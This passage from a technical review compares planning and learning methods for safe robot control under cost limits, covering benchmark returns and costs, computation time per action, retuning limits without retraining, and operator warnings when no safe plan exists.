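| Point button | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 26.9 | 15.9 |
| Car goal | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| Doggo goal | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| Ant goal | 38.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 27.5 | 21.8 |

SPOWL's average return was about four times SafeDreamer's, at a similar average episode cost of about 2.5. During training, however, SPOWL had the higher cost rate on five of the seven tasks. SafeDreamer's zero-cost results are limited evidence of safety, because a robot that barely attempts its task has few chances to hit anything.

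The gap between SPOWL and SafeDreamer is weak evidence about whether planning or learning works better, because both methods combine the two in some form and SPOWL uses a different world model, TD-MPC2. SafeDreamer failed on the Ant task because it can't start collecting data unless episodes last more than 16 steps, and the Ant's episodes can end sooner.

Comparing SPOWL with plain TD-MPC2, which plans without regard to cost, better shows how much return SPOWL gives up for safety. On the easier Point goal task, SPOWL kept 98% of TD-MPC2's return and cut the episode cost from 52 to 1.5. On the button task, which has moving obstacles called gremlins, it cut the cost from 103 to 5.4 but kept only 30% of the return, so moving obstacles remain difficult even for a method that both plans and learns.

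The two studies' results also differ on how best to build the world model. Reconstructing the camera images was essential for SafeDreamer's safety, but adding a similar training target to SPOWL lowered its reward without making it safer. The different inputs may explain this, because camera images contain far more information than SPOWL's few dozen sensor readings, and a small hazard can easily get lost when they are compressed.

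### The same question without a cost limit

Alver and Precup asked more generally when decision-time planning achieves a higher return than background planning. They considered settings where the agent receives a model, where it learns one as it acts, and where the task changes after training.

The first comparison used simple versions of decision-time and background planning. The decision-time planner simulates each available action followed by a fixed policy, and picks the action with the best result. The background planner, a variant of Dyna-Q, keeps improving its value estimates until they stop changing. Its final policy is therefore at least as good *in the model* as the decision-time planner's.

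Whether that policy is better in the real environment depends on whether the model ranks the two policies in the right order. If it does, the background planner does at least as well there, and if it doesn't, the decision-time planner does. Alver and Precup tested this with ten handmade models of a small grid world, moving the goal step by step from a wrong place in the first model to the right one in the last. Decision-time planning did better with the five worst models and background planning with the five best. When the agents learned their models from poor starting points, decision-time planning led at first and background planning overtook it later.

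This result depends more on how thoroughly an agent optimises against its model than on when it does so. The decision-time planner did better with bad models because it made only a small improvement to its policy. A modern planner that refines thousands of sequences at every step lacks this protection.

The outcome changed in modern versions with neural networks. On MiniGrid, a set of small navigation tasks, the decision-time planner searched with the learned model but trained its value estimates only on real experience. The background planner could also train its value estimates on simulated experience, and the more it used, the more slowly it learned. With simulated experience alone, it sometimes failed to reach good performance. Searching up to 15 steps ahead made the decision-time planner only slightly worse. Simulated experience isn't always this harmful, since LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag train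 their policies only on simulated steps and still learned most of their tasks.

Decision-time planning had its clearest advantage when the task changed. The background planner adapted slowly because its model kept producing experience that resembled the old tasks. On test tasks that neither agent had trained on, the decision-time planner did significantly better at every level of difficulty, because it could still improve its behaviour by searching.

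None of these experiments had a cost limit. Some of the MiniGrid tasks contained lava, but the agents learned to avoid it through reward alone. Alver and Precup also didn't compare how much real experience the two kinds needed or how long they took to respond.

*AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) uses policy updates where a planner would use search. At every decision, the agent copies its trained policy and critic, trains the copies on imagined rollouts from the current state, and acts with the improved policy. On several simulated robot tasks, AMBI was competitive with TD-MPC2, and on a walking humanoid its return rose with the amount of computation per decision. The gain depended strongly on updating the critic along with the policy. AMBI has no cost limit either, but a safe version would presumably have to update a cost critic in the same way, because the original cost critic would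 estimate the costs of the old policy.

### Computing time per action

Search at every step buys flexibility, and robustness in unfamiliar states, at the price of computation during use, as *World Models* puts the trade-off. Measured times vary by a factor of several hundred:

| Controller | Time per action |
|---|---|
| Younger's sampling planners, 512 sequences per round | 30 ms |
| The same planners, 32,768 sequences per round | 330 ms |
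| The same planners, 131,072 sequences per round | 1,430 ms |
| Younger's convex planner, ten-step horizon | 400 to 710 ms |
| Planner with learned proposals on a four-legged robot | about 3 ms |
| Planner that corrects a large policy | 27 ms |
| The large policy itself | 45 ms |

The hardware and tasks differ, so only large differences in computation time are meaningful. In Younger's measurements, 64 times as many sequences took only 11 times as long, because a graphics processor handles many sequences at once. Beyond that number, four times as many sequences took a little over four times as long.

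*Fast World Planner* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest planner in the table. Its policy proposes whole action sequences and learns from the planner's best results, so the search starts close to a good plan. Over three sets of simulated tasks, the planner had better average results with four rounds of refinement than comparable planners had with eight. On a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, it used three rounds and chose about 308 actions per second on a powerful graphics card. The robot kept walking when people pushed it.

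This planner has no cost limit, and predicting cost to enforce one would add some computation. A more serious problem is that a policy trained for reward may propose mostly unsafe action sequences, which a safe planner would have to discard. SPOWL takes its proposals from a safe policy, which seems better suited to a robot with a cost limit.

The last two rows are from *Back on Track* (2026), in which a planner corrects a trained policy when a monitor detects a problem. A planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds and a policy query takes 180 milliseconds. Each produces four actions, so the robot acts about 14 times per second when both run. Planning adds no time when the monitor is inactive. A planner with a compact world model can therefore be faster than the policy it corrects if the policy is large enough.

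A learner with a small policy network should still be faster than any planner with a network of similar size, because it needs only one pass through the network per action. That speed is a strong reason to use a learner on a small robot with a slow processor, but a much weaker reason on a robot that already carries a fast graphics card.

### Changing the limit without retraining

A planner's acceptance rule uses its cost limit directly, so a change to the limit takes effect at the next action. For example, lowering OSRP's limit from 25 to 2 reduces the threshold for a 15-step plan from 0.375 to 0.03.

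Younger's experiments show that such a change can work. They used the same trained model at every safety margin, and widening the margin alone made the robot much safer on the easier Point goal task. The widest margin had the opposite effect on the harder task, so an engineer would have to test a new setting before relying on it.

Huang and colleagues trained the learner, BSRP-Lag, separately at each of several cost limits, using 8 million steps per limit on the easier Point goal task and 4 million on the harder one. Lower limits brought the cost closer to zero, but on the easier task they also tended to reduce reward. A designer could in principle train one policy that takes the limit as an input, but it would need training over the whole range of limits it might be given.

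Combined methods lose some of the planner's flexibility. SPOWL's search takes its safety standard from the policy rather than from a fixed limit, so an engineer who wanted stricter behaviour would have to retrain the policy or add a separate limit. OSRP-Lag keeps its acceptance rule when the limit changes, but its cost critic would still estimate the cost of behaviour under the old limit until new experience corrected it.

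Changing a limit is also easier than changing what counts as harm. Both a camera-based planner with a learned cost network and a policy learner need examples of a new kind of hazard before they can avoid it.

### Recognising that no plan is safe

A planner checks action sequences before it acts, so it can report when none of them pass. OSRP already counts the sequences within its limit to decide when to use the fallback. An engineer could send that count to an operator, or make the robot brake when it reaches zero, with hardly any extra computation.

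The warning is more useful if few violations happen without one. In Younger's tests with margins of at least 0.1 metres, 12 of the convex planner's 720 episodes ended in a violation that the learned barrier had not flagged within the last ten steps. The sampling planners had between 5 and 13 such episodes, and the differences were not significant. The rate was below one episode in 50 for each of these planners.

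These figures depend on a barrier trained with measured distances to the nearest obstacle. A planner whose cost network misses a hazard would treat an unsafe plan as safe and drive into the hazard. A sampling planner can also give a false warning if it samples too few sequences.

SPOWL's switching is a poor substitute for such a warning, because when its planner finds nothing better than the policy, the policy may be excellent or about to collide with a wall. Comparing the policy's own estimated cost with a fixed limit would give a useful signal.

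A learner can give that kind of signal if engineers keep its cost critic running. A high cost estimate predicts trouble under the current policy, but another action might avoid it. To find out, the robot has to evaluate other actions, and doing that with a learned model is planning.

### Conditions that favour each kind

In the table, "with cost" marks experiments that measured safety as well as reward. "Reward only" marks experiments without a cost limit, whose results may not carry over to safe control.

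| Condition | Kind favoured | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles move | Planner, weakly | Experiment with cost, one task: Huang and colleagues. The planner's advantage was in reward, and the learner also handled traffic |
| The task needs a precise manoeuvre | Learner, or a planner with proposals from a good policy | Experiment with cost for the learner: Huang and colleagues. The second option is an inference from SPOWL's results |
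| The robot has many joints and little training | Learner | Experiment with cost, one task: *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* |
| The dynamics are simple and quick to learn | Planner, for reward | Experiment with cost, one task: the same paper |
| Reward lies beyond the horizon | Learner, or a planner with a reward critic | Experiment with cost: the test of LAMBDA without its policy, and SafeLOOP |
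| Harm lies beyond the horizon | Either kind with an accurate cost critic, or a planner with a terminal safe set | Argument for the critic; experiment for the safe set, on a robot arm |
| The robot has little computing power | Learner | Argument, supported by separate timings |
| The safety margin changes after training | Planner | Experiment with cost: Younger. No learner took part |
| The task changes after training | Planner | Experiment, reward only: Alver and Precup |
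| An operator needs a warning that no safe plan was found | Planner | Experiment with cost: Younger. No learner took part |
| A good policy and a good model are both available | Combination | Experiment with cost: SPOWL against its own planner and policy |
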